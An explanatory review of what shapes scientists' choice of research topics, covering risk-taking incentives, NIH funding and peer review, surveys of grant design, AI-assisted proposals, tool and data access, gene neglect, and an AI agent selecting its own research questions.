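The model's most important assumption is that the community cannot observe effort. If it could, it could protect scientists from failure and still get the best level of risk, even without observing risk. The argument is therefore less relevant to large projects in space exploration or particle physics, where members of huge teams can see one another working. It may also be weaker for scientists who love their work. The model assumes that scientists need an incentive to put in effort, but these scientists need less of one, so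 the community could give them more protection from failure.

Gross and Bergstrom also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project. Scientists with several projects can use the safe ones to protect themselves, as Tatum did when he and Lederberg looked for gene exchange in bacteria. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied a group of large laboratories that had to divide their resources between safe and high-variance projects. The laboratories explored extensively, which made them considerably more productive. A large laboratory can presumably survive many failures that would end a postdoc's career. But funders may discourage its head from taking risks if they judge applications for new grants by the output of earlier ones.

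### Selection among laboratories

Safe research could also spread through training, without anyone deciding to be cautious. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated this process and found that it often favours risk-taking. Successful laboratories train many of the people who go on to run their own, and students tend to copy their supervisors, so caution would become more common over the generations if cautious laboratories placed more students.

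Her simulations begin with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. Conservative laboratories succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit each time they do. Risk-taking laboratories earn more per success but have a much lower chance of succeeding, which varies from one laboratory to another. In each round, the laboratories attempt projects and accumulate credit. The oldest laboratory in a random sample then closes, and the laboratory with the most credit in another sample produces a new one, which inherits its attitude to risk.

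In one set of runs, a risky success was worth ten units. About a third of the risk-taking laboratories had no chance of success, and the best had a chance of only 18%. Risk-taking laboratories earned an average of 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for conservative ones, yet each type took over equally often. This happened because only the top laboratories reproduced, and a risk-taking laboratory with an 18% chance of success averaged 1.8 units per round, more than twice the average for any conservative laboratory.

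Fiercer competition helped risk-takers in O'Connor's simulations. When O'Connor picked each winner from a larger sample, laboratories with good but unspectacular records had less chance of placing students. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition for academic jobs makes science more conservative. Both could be right, since competition might lead individual scientists to choose safer projects while giving the few risk-takers who succeed more influence over the next generation.

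Risk-taking does less well if students can't repeat their supervisor's success. A student of an economist who builds models of household bargaining can build more of them, but a student of Einstein can't count on producing another theory of relativity. O'Connor varied the chance that a new risk-taking laboratory would inherit its parent's success rate rather than draw a new one at random. When a risky success was worth seven units, conservative laboratories usually took over if inheritance was unlikely, and risk-takers did better as it became more likely. Risk-taking could still spread without any inheritance if the rewards were high enough. When a success was worth nearly 16 units, risk-takers won every run.

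O'Connor presents the model as showing how selection could work, and she did not fit it to data on real laboratories. The model also leaves out the short time young researchers have to prove themselves. A student who joins a brilliant, risk-taking laboratory may need a publication within three or four years to get a job, but her risky project may have produced nothing by then.

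## How funding steers the choice of topic

Few scientists can pay for their own research, so they usually need a funder to approve their projects. Funders can influence topics by setting aside money for subjects they want studied, and their reviewers can reject certain kinds of proposal. Scientists who expect a rejection may also change their plans before they apply, so the project they most wanted to do never reaches a reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research.

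### Paying scientists to change topic

Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own topics. NIH also issues targeted calls, which invite proposals on a topic it has named and come with money set aside. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi, a programme officer at NIH for 22 years, describes how staff developed these calls by looking for gaps, such as a disease that hardly anyone had proposed to study. In later years, outside experts then voted on each idea in a public meeting. A special panel could judge the resulting proposals against one another, so a proposal on a rare disease didn't have to compete with one on cancer.

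Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. He matched roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the calls they could have answered, producing 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. For each pair, he measured how closely the call resembled the scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare shared topics. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800.

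How closely a call matched a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply far more than money did. In most of the checks that Myers reports, raising similarity by one standard deviation (a common unit for how much a quantity varies) increased the chance of applying three to nine times as much as raising the sum on offer by one standard deviation. The effect was concentrated among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So even a scientist whose work is closer to a call than that of 80% of her colleagues is unlikely to apply.

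A larger sum attracts more rivals, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning and makes the effect of money look smaller than it is. Myers adjusted for this by estimating how many rivals each scientist could expect, based on how close everyone else's work was to the call. The estimated effect of money was then 70% to 90% larger, but the similarity between a scientist's own work and the call still mattered more.

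Myers's main estimate is that expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) must quadruple to move a scientist one standard deviation further from her past work. The abstract of his 2018 working paper, reprinted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. In the published abstract, Myers replaces the dollar figure with the word "substantial", but the appendix still includes the fourfold estimate.

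One standard deviation is a fairly short distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her average next project would be about as close to that work as a study of a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV) in the same species. A trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be one standard deviation closer. If the estimate is right, she would be equally happy with the dengue trial or with the SIV study at four times the expected funding.

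Some of this cost is practical, since a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and new methods take time to learn. Some of it may reflect her enjoyment of studying dengue, and Myers's method can't separate the two. The method may also overstate the cost if NIH offers more money for topics that it expects scientists to find unappealing. This is plausible because NIH staff told him that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in what scientists were already proposing. But the method could understate the cost because Congress also asks NIH for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying, and lobbyists tend to favour diseases on which scientists have good prospects of progress.

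Targeted calls may still be good value. In the 2018 version of his paper, Myers found that the costs and benefits of targeted and open funding were about the same. By 2020 he thought the extra cost of targeted calls might be more than offset, because the scientists who applied to them were more productive. A funder can also increase research on a topic by paying scientists who already work on it or on something similar to do more, so that no one has to change topic much. This works less well when there are no such scientists.

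### What reviewers penalize

A scientist who proposes her own topic has to persuade a panel of other scientists to support it. The standard NIH grant for scientists who run their own laboratories comes in cycles, and when one ends, the scientist can compete for another. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 of these cycles between 1980 and 2015 to see whether the NIH renewed grants less often when the work had been risky.

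Azoulay and Greenblatt measured the risk of each grant in four ways, based on the papers it produced. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after accounting for differences between scientists, institutions and types of grant.

| Measure of risk | What it captures | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The gap in citations between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 |
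| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's work but ignore the work it built on | 11.1 |
| Pivot | The share of topic combinations that were new to the scientist | 6.9 |
| Standing out | The share of topic combinations that no comparable NIH grantee was proposing | 4.0 |

These differences are large. NIH renewed about 45% of the least risky grants, so a rate 11.1 points lower means almost a quarter fewer renewals.

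However, more novel grants had a higher chance of renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk because novel research isn't always risky. For example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal in the 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion but was simple to test. Funders want to support new ideas, and they may prefer ones that will probably work. But standing out from other grantees, which is also a kind of novelty, lowered the chance of renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt also cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, published in 2016, in which evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals.

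The renewal figures reflect more than reviewers' opinions. NIH does not publish rejected applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't distinguish scientists who were turned down from those who never applied. A scientist whose work has moved to a new topic might reasonably seek a new grant instead of a renewal, which would create an apparent penalty for pivots even if reviewers had nothing against them. Reviewers may also have been responding to poor results, since a grant scores highly on extreme outcomes only if at least one of its papers attracted few citations for its age. But the data also exclude proposals that never won a first grant, which may include the riskiest ones, so Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound on the true penalty.

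Panels can penalize risk even when most of their members like a proposal. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The cautious proposal gets an 8 from everyone, while the risky one gets 10, 10 and 3. The cautious proposal has the higher average, 8 to 7.7, but it would lose if the panel dropped each proposal's lowest score. Gross and Bergstrom's model centres on another problem, which is that reviewers may find it hard to tell bad luck from lack of effort.

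Some penalty for risk may be sensible, because scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think it is too large. First, the penalty was larger in novel areas and for inexperienced investigators, where reviewers know least about what a project might yield and so would learn most from letting it go ahead. Second, among the grants that NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often. The second reason is weaker. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the ones they renew should be better than average, but this doesn't tell us how good the rejected ones would have been.

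NIH does run special programmes for risky research. In 2021 they made 106 awards, which was 1.4% of the number of comparable grants.

### Changing plans before applying

If scientists know that reviewers dislike risk, they can propose safer projects. Grant records contain little evidence of these decisions, so researchers have tried asking scientists about them.

Fast Grants, a private programme that gave scientists quick funding for Covid-19 research, surveyed its recipients about their work in general. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) reports that 78% would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that the changes included more ambitious research, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. The programme's organizers concluded that grants were preventing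 some of the world's best scientists from following their own judgment.

These scientists were probably more frustrated with ordinary funders than most of their colleagues were. They had all turned to an unusually fast and flexible source of money, and 64% said the work it funded would not otherwise have happened. They may also have overstated how much bolder they would be if given the freedom, since saying so is easy.

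Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed a much broader group: 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities, in subjects from engineering to history. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant to spend on any research project, and randomly varied its amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make. The table shows the share who picked each change and the effect of doubling the money or the time, converted from Myers and Tham's estimates.

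| Change | Share who picked it | Effect of twice the money (points) | Effect of twice the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Work faster | 36% | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Pursue new directions | 33% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | −0.2 | +1.2 |

Even doubling a grant made little difference to what professors said they would do. Funders usually make smaller changes, perhaps 15% to 30%, which Myers and Tham calculate would shift choices by only one or two percentage points. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, only the effects on speed and the effect of money on ongoing projects were clearly distinguishable from chance.

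Surprisingly, larger grants made professors less inclined to start something new. One possible reason is that people with the right skills for a new direction are hard to find, so scientists with a lot of money to spend put it into existing projects.

Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones, a difference that the averages don't show. Doubling the length of a grant raised the share who chose riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. This may be because a scientist whose job depends on a review in three years gains little from knowing that her funding will last for eight.

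These small effects need not contradict the Fast Grants survey, because the two surveys made different comparisons. Fast Grants asked scientists to compare constrained and unconstrained funding. None of the grants in Myers and Tham's survey restricted the topic, and only the amount and length varied. Suppose half of all professors would take more risks if nobody restricted their choice of project, whatever the size of the grant. The Fast Grants question would then reveal a large effect even though comparing large grants with small ones would reveal none.

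The finding that 53% of professors picked riskier projects only slightly supports the Fast Grants result. Everyone had to pick two changes out of five, so random answers would have given each option 40%. Professors picked riskier projects somewhat more often than that and new directions somewhat less often.

A single grant may also be too small a share of a professor's funding to change much. On average, the professors already had about $431,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. A professor who has to satisfy an ordinary review panel next year may not want to spend this year's unrestricted money on a project that could leave her with nothing to report. If so, scientists might change their plans a great deal if all their funding were unrestricted, even if a single unrestricted grant would not have that effect.

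In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared leading biomedical scientists funded by NIH with others funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization whose grants are larger, longer and generally less restrictive. As Myers and Tham summarize the results, the Howard Hughes scientists published more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact, and they were more likely to change the direction of their research. This is what we would expect if they took more risks. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the money, the time or the freedom was responsible, and the institute may have picked people who were already bolder. Most of these elite scientists also had secure jobs or could expect to get them, so they resembled the tenured professors whom longer grants made more willing to take risks.

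### Proposals written with AI

Many applicants now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help write their proposals. Developers train these models on existing text, including papers and descriptions of funded projects, so they might draw applicants towards research that funders already support. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in public award records and in confidential proposals from two large American universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside clinical medicine. The sample included 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

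Qian and colleagues used the wording of each project's abstract to estimate how much of it a language model had modified. They also measured how far the abstract's content was from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, and ranked the projects by this distance. When a scientist used more AI, her projects tended to be closer to recently funded work. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in the distance ranking of about five percentile points for NSF awards and about four for NIH awards.

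AI-written prose tends to sound alike, so the projects might have seemed more similar only because of their wording. To check, the team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the projects' ideas were also more conventional.

It is less clear that AI made the proposals more conventional. Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same scientist, so the result can't be explained by conventional scientists using AI more. But a scientist might choose her topics first, then write her most original proposal without AI and use a chatbot to help with a routine one.

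At NIH, the same increase in AI use was also associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher. The two findings could mean that NIH rewards applicants for staying close to what it already funds, which would fit the penalty for standing out that Azoulay and Greenblatt found. But AI may also help by making proposals clearer, and at NSF, projects with more AI involvement were also less distinctive but showed no detectable difference in success.

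### US funding since 2025

The US government has changed its research funding drastically since early 2025. *Why U.S. science funding needs reform* (Vergano, 2026) reports that NIH terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025 and that NSF has been instructed to favour research on artificial intelligence. New grants also became harder to win. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) cites figures showing that NIH funded about 3,500 fewer grants in the 2025 fiscal year than its average over the previous decade. At NIH's National Cancer Institute, the success rate fell from about one applicant in ten to one in twenty-five.

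NIH has also cut back its targeted calls. Ginexi counts 83% fewer funding announcements of all kinds in 2025 than in recent years, and says each NIH institute could submit only five targeted ones for approval. NIH now relies more on broad announcements, under which scientists propose their own topics. This gives scientists more freedom in principle, but awards must also match the administration's priorities. Political appointees approve a list of "Highlighted Topics", which has no money or special review panels attached. Ginexi strongly opposes these changes and learned about some of them from former colleagues, so her account of how officials make decisions is less certain than her count of announcements.

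If Myers is right, the old calls drew few scientists far from their previous work, so losing those calls may not change what most scientists study. The loss could matter more to the few who already worked on a neglected disease and relied on a panel that understood it.

Researchers have measured the effects on careers better than the effects on topics. Almeida (2026), in *Survey*, summarizes a poll by the news organization STAT of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, in which more than 40% had cancelled planned projects and more than a quarter had laid off staff. Almeida doesn't say which projects the researchers cancelled or what they did instead. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine in March 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from what they recalled thinking six months earlier. If many of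 them leave, and some topics lose more people than others, the mix of research will change even if those who stay keep their topics.

Some scientists have changed their proposals to keep their funding. Michael Green, a doctoral student at Duke University, had an NIH grant to study why sick people don't seek medical care. According to Vergano, in July 2025 a grant officer gave him a week to remove any language about diversity, equity and inclusion, but couldn't tell him what that covered. Green removed the word "Black" and links to studies in which Black patients described discrimination by doctors. Four months later he was still waiting for an answer. He may have planned to do the same study anyway. If many applicants have made similar edits, anyone who infers topics from the wording of grants will wrongly conclude that scientists have abandoned subjects they still study.

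## What can be done with the tools at hand

A scientist with a grant still can't answer a question if no method exists for it or nobody in her laboratory can use the method. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura examined how such limits shaped cancer research in the United States. Until 1986, she interviewed scientists, students and administrators and observed work in university and company laboratories.

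Her account builds on her study the year before of what makes a problem doable. Besides the right skills and equipment, a scientist needs an experiment that can address the question and people outside the laboratory, such as funders and journal editors, who want the result.

One senior scientist she describes had spent his career studying how radiation makes cells in a dish turn cancerous. By the early 1980s, other researchers were arguing that cancer begins when something alters certain normal genes, called proto-oncogenes. He wanted to know whether radiation mutated or moved these genes, and whether it damaged cells in a way that helped a virus's cancer gene insert itself into their DNA. His laboratory could irradiate cells but had no experience with recombinant DNA, the set of techniques for cutting, joining and copying genes, so he sent a student to learn them in a nearby laboratory.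 The student returned with the skills to do the experiment, and funders were already interested in research on cancer genes. He could also keep using what he knew about radiation, so the new project was a fairly small change of direction.

He could do this because the techniques had become much easier to learn. Molecular biologists had once needed "golden hands" to separate pieces of DNA in a centrifuge, and few tried until companies sold equipment that did the job another way. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, tested how easy his method was by giving it to a student who had never read a DNA sequence. The student worked out about 1,000 letters in seven months. By 1986, machines routinely did work that had once been enough for a doctoral thesis. Laboratories could also order enzymes by post and follow recipes from a manual published in 1982.

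The NIH supported 54 projects on cancer genes in 1983, at $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, at $103.2 million. It created this category only in 1983, so some of the growth may come from officials relabelling work already under way. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

Fujimura's evidence can't show how much of this was due to the tools, because a promising theory, new jobs and a lot of money arrived at the same time. One graduate student told her that he moved from immunology to a cancer gene called *c-myc* because his professor pointed out that there was funding for it. He thought he could change topics later if the work turned out not to matter.

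### Which genes biologists study

Human genes allow a more precise test, because biologists have a nearly complete list of them and can measure features that make each one easy or hard to study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict how many papers had been published on each gene. They began with 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length, the electric charge of its protein and the amount of that protein in cells. They fitted a statistical model to 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data, used it to predict the number of papers on the rest, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

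The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers of papers was 0.64, where 1 means the model ordered the genes perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance. If both rankings come from bell-shaped scores, the model would correctly pick the more studied of two random genes roughly 73% of the time. The model did almost as well with just 15 of the features as with all 430. Scientists had already suspected that these 15 affected how easily older methods could be used on a gene. For example, a protein is easier to isolate if cells make a lot of it.

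The predictions improved when Stoeger and colleagues added information about earlier research, including studies of matching genes in other species such as mice, flies and yeast.

| Information given to the model | Rank correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|
| The gene's features | 0.64 |
| Features and the year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
| Features and the years of the first papers on matching genes in other species | 0.81 |
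| Features and the number of papers on matching genes in other species | 0.87 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, since biologists may study a mouse gene because its human counterpart is already popular. The dates of the first reports on each gene are more informative. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 make up 16% of all human genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The first numbered member of a gene family, such as *AKT1*, also tends to have more papers than the second, *AKT2*, though the two are closely related. This gap looks like the effect of a head start, but biologists may have found *AKT1* first because it was more abundant or did more.

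Biologists do give some weight to a gene's importance. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in genome-wide studies. But the NIH's spending on each gene followed ease of study and past research more closely than known links to disease. A model based on the genes' features and past research on matching genes predicted spending with a rank correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 pieces of information about diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease information alone gave 0.43. Even 0.43 may overstate the influence of disease on spending, because biologists find more disease links for genes they study more.

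Two genes show how loose these relationships are. Most adult tissues contain no detectable RNA from *TERT*, which would normally predict few papers. But biologists study it heavily because its absence stops cells from multiplying too much, and they get around the lack of RNA by activating the gene artificially. *C1orf106* has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and often turns up in studies of gene activity. Yet nobody followed it up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues published their paper, when biologists found that it helps regulate the junctions between cells that line organs.

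### Where the unfamiliar genes disappear

A gene could be neglected because experiments rarely flag it, because the scientists who see the result don't pursue it, or because later scientists don't take it up. Richardson and colleagues compared these explanations using their 148 studies of gene activity and three other types of experiment that test thousands of genes at once.

| What the experiments looked for | Studies | Genes flagged | Flagged genes named in a title or abstract |
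|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Effects of disabling genes with CRISPR | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Proteins that bind to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Gene variants linked to traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

The low percentages alone don't show neglect, because an abstract has room for only a few genes, and 161 genes from 148 studies is about one per study. In the gene-activity studies, the flagged genes were about as well studied as human genes in general, so the experiments were not simply missing the obscure ones. But the genes named in the abstracts were much better studied. Later papers that cited these experiments named 692 of the flagged genes, which were about as well studied as those in the original abstracts. So most of the narrowing toward well-studied genes happened between the experiment and the finished paper.

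Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether a scientist dropped an unfamiliar gene while planning further experiments or only while writing. A biologist may also mention a famous gene in the abstract to help readers see what the study is about, but then spend the next three years studying an obscure one.

Richardson and colleagues found that papers focused on less studied genes have typically received more citations since 2001, although research from around the turn of the millennium had found that such papers received fewer. Among papers that used genome-wide methods, the team found no significant relationship either way. A biologist who features a less studied gene in the abstract of a genome-wide study therefore has little to lose in citations.

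This is weaker evidence about which gene she should spend years on. The publication filter excludes failed projects on obscure genes, and the published ones may have had unusually striking results. Citations per paper also don't show how long the paper took. The risk of having nothing to publish could still be a good reason to avoid an obscure gene, though fear of being ignored is a poor one.

Richardson and colleagues themselves benefited from following up an obscure gene. They built software that shows biologists how well studied their flagged genes are and which would be practical to pursue. Using an early version, they noticed *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in relation to ageing. It becomes less active in older mice, and other scientists had shown that cells need it to copy long genes into RNA. This suggested that long genes might become less active with age, which the team confirmed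 in several species and published in December 2022. Two other groups published similar findings within about three months, so *Sfpq* was probably not the only route to the discovery.

### Hard to study, or merely unfamiliar?

A more recent analysis suggests that biologists may have practical reasons for neglecting some genes. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) compared the 500 most studied genes with a sample of little-studied ones. A typical little-studied gene was about a quarter as active, averaged across tissues. Little-studied genes also tended to have evolved more recently and to be active in fewer tissues. A gene active only in one part of the eye may be impossible to study in the cells a laboratory normally grows, and a gene that evolved recently may have no counterpart in mice or flies.

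Across 17,353 genes, activity had the strongest relationship with the number of papers about a gene. After accounting for evolutionary age and the number of tissues a gene was active in, a gene one standard deviation more active had roughly 60% more papers. A gene one standard deviation younger had about 17% fewer, and the number of tissues made little further difference.

These features are only indirect measures of difficulty. Genes that are old and active everywhere may also do more essential work, so biologists might study them for their importance. The analysis did not measure how long it takes to make an antibody for each gene or how often an experiment on it fails.

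Difficulty explains why biologists chose certain genes in the 1980s better than it explains why they still choose them. Stoeger and colleagues looked at the 27% of genes that had never received a full paper's worth of attention. For 83% of these genes, public databases held information that could help biologists plan experiments, and for a quarter they held at least three types of such information. This information can't replace a working antibody, but it puts many of these genes within reach.

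The pattern has nevertheless been very stable. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured how unequally knowledge is spread across human proteins, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Inequality stayed high from 2013 to 2022, although a programme to study neglected proteins began in 2017. The programme covered only three protein families, so it may have helped those without changing the overall figure. The study also found only a weak correlation between how often papers mention a protein and how much the main database records about its function. Either many papers on famous proteins add little about their function, or the database's curators haven't caught up.

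One reason for this stability is that scientists make tools for the genes they study. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 features that might affect which flagged genes scientists name, and 33 of them mattered in at least one type of experiment. Among the yes-or-no features, the most informative was whether a public collection held a plasmid for the gene, a ring of DNA used to put the gene into cells. Scientists may choose genes with plasmids because they are easier to work on. But they also make plasmids for genes they are already studying, and Richardson and colleagues cautiously favour this explanation. Both could be true, in which case a small early advantage would keep growing.

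Suppose a one-year project on a famous gene yields 1 unit of knowledge. A one-year project on an obscure gene yields 1.5, but the biologist must first spend a year making an antibody and a mutant mouse.

| Projects on the obscure gene | Total years | Value | Value of spending those years on famous genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The obscure gene is worth the effort only if she expects to do at least three projects on it, and a doctoral student may not have time for that many. But if she shares the mouse, other laboratories can start at once, and each gets 1.5 units a year instead of 1. The field then benefits from her first year of work even if she doesn't. Funders therefore have a reason to pay for tools directly, especially for genes that no single laboratory would find worth the investment.

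People often call this habit of searching where it is easiest the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. His search is foolish only if he dropped them somewhere else. Biologists don't know where the important discoveries are, so it is sensible to start with genes they can study. The habit becomes wasteful when a field is mature, as in Rzhetsky and colleagues' simulations, or when new tools have made other genes easier to study.

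### Opening up mice and satellite images

The gene studies are correlational, so they can't show that biologists would choose differently if they had different tools. A change in the rules for using genetically engineered mice provides better evidence. The chemical company DuPont held patents on two ways of making these mice. One produced onco mice, which are prone to cancer, and the other produced Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can delete a gene in a chosen tissue or at a chosen time. Academics who wanted to use them had to get a costly licence and report to DuPont on their progress every year. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH signed agreements with DuPont, after which researchers needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

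*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. The study linked 2,171 engineered mice to the papers that first described them (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). Scientists who use a mouse usually cite its original paper, so the citing papers show how it was used. If a citing paper has a subject keyword that no earlier one had, someone has probably used the mouse for something new.

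New keywords normally become rarer as a mouse gets older, so simply comparing the years before and after the agreements would be misleading. Murray and colleagues therefore compared the DuPont mice with knock-out mice, which scientists make by disabling a gene and which the agreements did not cover. Suppose the average DuPont mouse gained 10 new keywords a year before the agreements and 12 afterwards, while the average knock-out mouse went from 10 to 6. The estimated effect of the agreements would be

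(12 − 10) − (6 − 10) = 6 new keywords a year,

three times the increase that a simple comparison would show. These numbers are invented, but the real changes went in the same directions. New keywords continued to decline for the knock-out mice and rose for the others. Most of the additional citations came from scientists who had not used the mice before, often at institutions that were also new to them.

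Murray and colleagues also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. Such a fall might have been a reason to keep the old restrictions. The high price had probably discouraged speculative uses most. A laboratory already getting good results with the mice could justify paying to continue, but one with an odd idea would have had to pay before knowing whether the idea was any good.

The comparison would exaggerate the effect if scientists had been about to find more uses for Cre-lox and Onco mice anyway. It also can't separate the effect of the fee from that of the annual reports, and some scientists may have minded telling a company their plans more than paying. The newcomers may have used the mice to study questions they already had, so topics that were new to research on these mice may not have been new to the scientists. Even so, the comparison provides much stronger evidence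 than the gene correlations do that access to a tool affects which projects scientists carry out.

Access to data can have a similar effect. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020) examined how research changed when images from Landsat, the longest-running satellite record of the Earth's surface, became cheaper and easier to share. It covered about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors, matched to almost 3,000 study locations. Better access substantially increased the amount and quality of research using the images. The locations show which parts of the world scientists chose to study, while keywords give only indirect evidence of this.

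In both cases, wider access made research more varied. Whether access broadens research or concentrates it, as in the streetlight effect, depends on what becomes available. Landsat covers nearly all the world's land, so cheaper images let scientists study places that had been too expensive before. An excellent dataset about one lake would probably draw them towards that lake. A plasmid for an already famous gene would probably also concentrate research, whereas a library of plasmids for every human gene would be more likely to broaden it. Benchmarks and computing hardware may steer machine learning researchers in similar ways.

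### Questions chosen by AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and run programs by themselves, have begun to choose research questions. They are useful for studying doability because they can record the options they reject, which scientists rarely do. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Ko Fujimura, October 2026) reports five runs in which an agent chose its own question, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. Nobody gave it a topic or research advice.

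The agent wrote 77 candidate questions over the five runs, covering nine areas, including health, energy and cultural heritage. The final choices were much less varied. Four of the five papers used a new kind of dataset that summarizes a year of satellite images of each place as a list of numbers. The last two papers also used the same inventory of American wetlands. No run had access to the others' work.

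In the recorded runs, the availability of tools and data narrowed the agent's choice of questions. In one run, the question with the second-highest score was whether software that separates sounds would preserve faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it couldn't download the software. In another case, it would have needed permission to use an archive of weather forecasts. The agent also rejected questions whose answers it couldn't check against public data. A scientist might have requested access or made new recordings.

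However, the instructions explain much of this. They suggested social problems that could be studied with open data, and told the agent to start from technologies that had become possible since about 2024 and to make sure it could check its results against public records. Few datasets meet all these conditions. Ko Fujimura acknowledges this. The five runs also used only one model as the researcher, so they can't show what AI agents would choose in general.

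Thirteen earlier test runs suggest that the agent's choice of problems is sensitive to its instructions. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent mostly studied computer systems and software. In one of these runs, 7 of its 15 ideas were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited its storage and computing time, and it seems to have turned those limits into research topics. In the next run, Ko Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting social problems and open data, and 14 of the 15 ideas were about social problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not be the only cause of the shift.

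Two other AI models reviewed the five final papers and gave them good marks for correctness but low marks for originality, which averaged 3.0 out of 5 from one reviewer and 2.2 from the other. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. The agent had found questions it could answer in half a day on a laptop, but had more trouble finding questions with surprising answers.

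## Staying with a topic, switching and specializing

A scientist's skills and equipment usually suit problems close to her past work better than distant ones, which limits what she can take on next. But she rarely has to choose between staying with a topic and leaving it. Thomas Gieryn's 1978 paper distinguished between keeping a problem, adding one and dropping one, and a scientist can do all three in the same year. Suppose a biologist studying how liver cells respond to a drug starts a project on kidney cells. If she continues the liver work, she has added a problem, and if she stops, she has replaced one, though her first paper on kidneys would look the same in both cases. Adding is safer, because the liver work can still produce papers if the kidney project fails.

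### How far scientists move

Physicists are convenient to study because the journals of the American Physical Society long labelled papers with subject codes, which divide physics into 67 main topics, such as superconductivity. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017) used these codes in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* to compare the first eight and last eight papers that each of 14,715 physicists published in the society's journals between 1976 and 2009. They scored each physicist's change in topics on a scale from 0 (an identical mix) to 1 (no topics in common).

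Most physicists changed their research topics little, and the number of physicists fell exponentially as the size of the change grew. A few changed topics completely. To find out what produced this pattern, Jia and colleagues altered the publication records and measured the change again.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first paper on each subject | A moderate change became the most common |
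| Shuffle the order of each physicist's papers | Large changes became much rarer |
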